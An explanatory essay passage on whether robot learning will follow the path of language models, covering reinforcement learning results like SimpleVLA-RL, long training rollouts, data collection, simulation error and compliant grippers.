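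GRPO also works on robots almost unchanged once actions are represented as tokens, because the network supplies a probability for each token. SimpleVLA-RL (September 2025) used software written for training language models and gave a simulated robot a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. On a set of long household-style tasks, the success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task rose from about 17% to about 92%. In one task, the demonstrations showed the arm grasping a can and carrying it to its place, but the policy learned to push the can there instead.

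Policies that never succeeded before this reinforcement learning learned nothing from it. The same is true of language models, but it is a change for robotics, where policies were normally trained from random weights. The reward was equally sparse, and demonstrations now give policies the starting ability that pretraining gives language models in mathematics.

Groups of attempts are harder to collect on physical robots. On these robots, Physical Intelligence conditions its policy on advantages instead. Other teams also train on physical robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* (2026) describes FIND, a framework that uses reinforcement learning in real conditions to improve vision-language-action models.

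Language model training has meanwhile become inconvenient in some of the ways robotics is, because a single attempt at a task can take longer than a robot's attempt to fold a shirt. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft's figures for one day of a production run. Attempts at software engineering tasks took a median of 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science.

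### Will robot learning follow the same path?

In November 2026, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicted in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will repeat the history of language models. First comes imitation on a very large scale, then imitation of carefully chosen examples, and finally reinforcement learning. Vedder places robotics between the first two stages. Laboratories are collecting demonstrations and correcting their policies with methods based on DAgger, but people cannot supply enough corrections to make the robot reliable at every new task. The remaining research problem is therefore to make reinforcement learning work. Vedder is confident that the answer is "real to sim to real", which means building a conventional simulation from real scenes, training the policy in it, and returning the policy to the real robot.

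*The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) draws the same parallel, and the method has attracted commercial interest. World Labs announced in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that it had acquired SceniX, which turns one physical task into many simulated variations. World Labs sells this kind of technology, so its enthusiasm is not independent evidence.

One of Vedder's arguments, that reinforcement learning stopped language models from being confidently wrong, overstates what a reward for correct answers does. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, guessing can only help, so the reward gives the model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. The claim that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at mathematics and programming is much easier to defend, and the prediction about robots depends only on that claim.

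Data is an obvious difficulty because robotics, as Vedder admits, has no equivalent of the web. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Companies are trying to create a substitute. 机器之心 reports that the robot maker Figure pays people to film themselves doing everyday tasks. In four months it collected more than 16 million videos from 108 countries, and it now receives 30 minutes of new video every second, or almost five years of video per day. But a video of a person's hands does not record the forces involved or the commands a robot's motors would need. Levine thinks a model needs a base of real robot data first, and can then make better use of other sources.

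Simulation is a more serious problem because it is where the comparison with language models is weakest. When a language model trains on mathematics, appending a token works the same way in training and in use, and a proof checker does not become less accurate outside the laboratory. A physics simulator is approximate, and a policy can learn to depend on its errors. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) reports that Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result to a real robot without adjustment, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation that captures what matters also takes a lot of labor.

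Contact with objects is especially hard to simulate accurately. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, calls the remaining error the "last centimeter gap". In one test, a robot trained in simulation had to pick up objects from a table 6 millimeters higher than expected. With a rigid gripper, it lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a gripper that gives way slightly on contact, and no change to the training, it lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%. The gripper compensated for an error in the simulator, and language has no counterpart to this kind of mechanical remedy.

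Some researchers doubt the sequence. Jun Jin of the University of Alberta gave a talk in May 2026 titled *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, and proposes scaling up robots' own experience instead. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, is more interested in robots that learn a task from a demonstration given as a prompt. If that works well, a robot may not need separate training for each new task.

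Vedder's forecast seems right about the order of the steps, since the best robot policies already combine pretraining, demonstrations and some reinforcement learning. The timing is much less certain. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, expects a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT in two or three years if things go well, and in five to ten if they don't.
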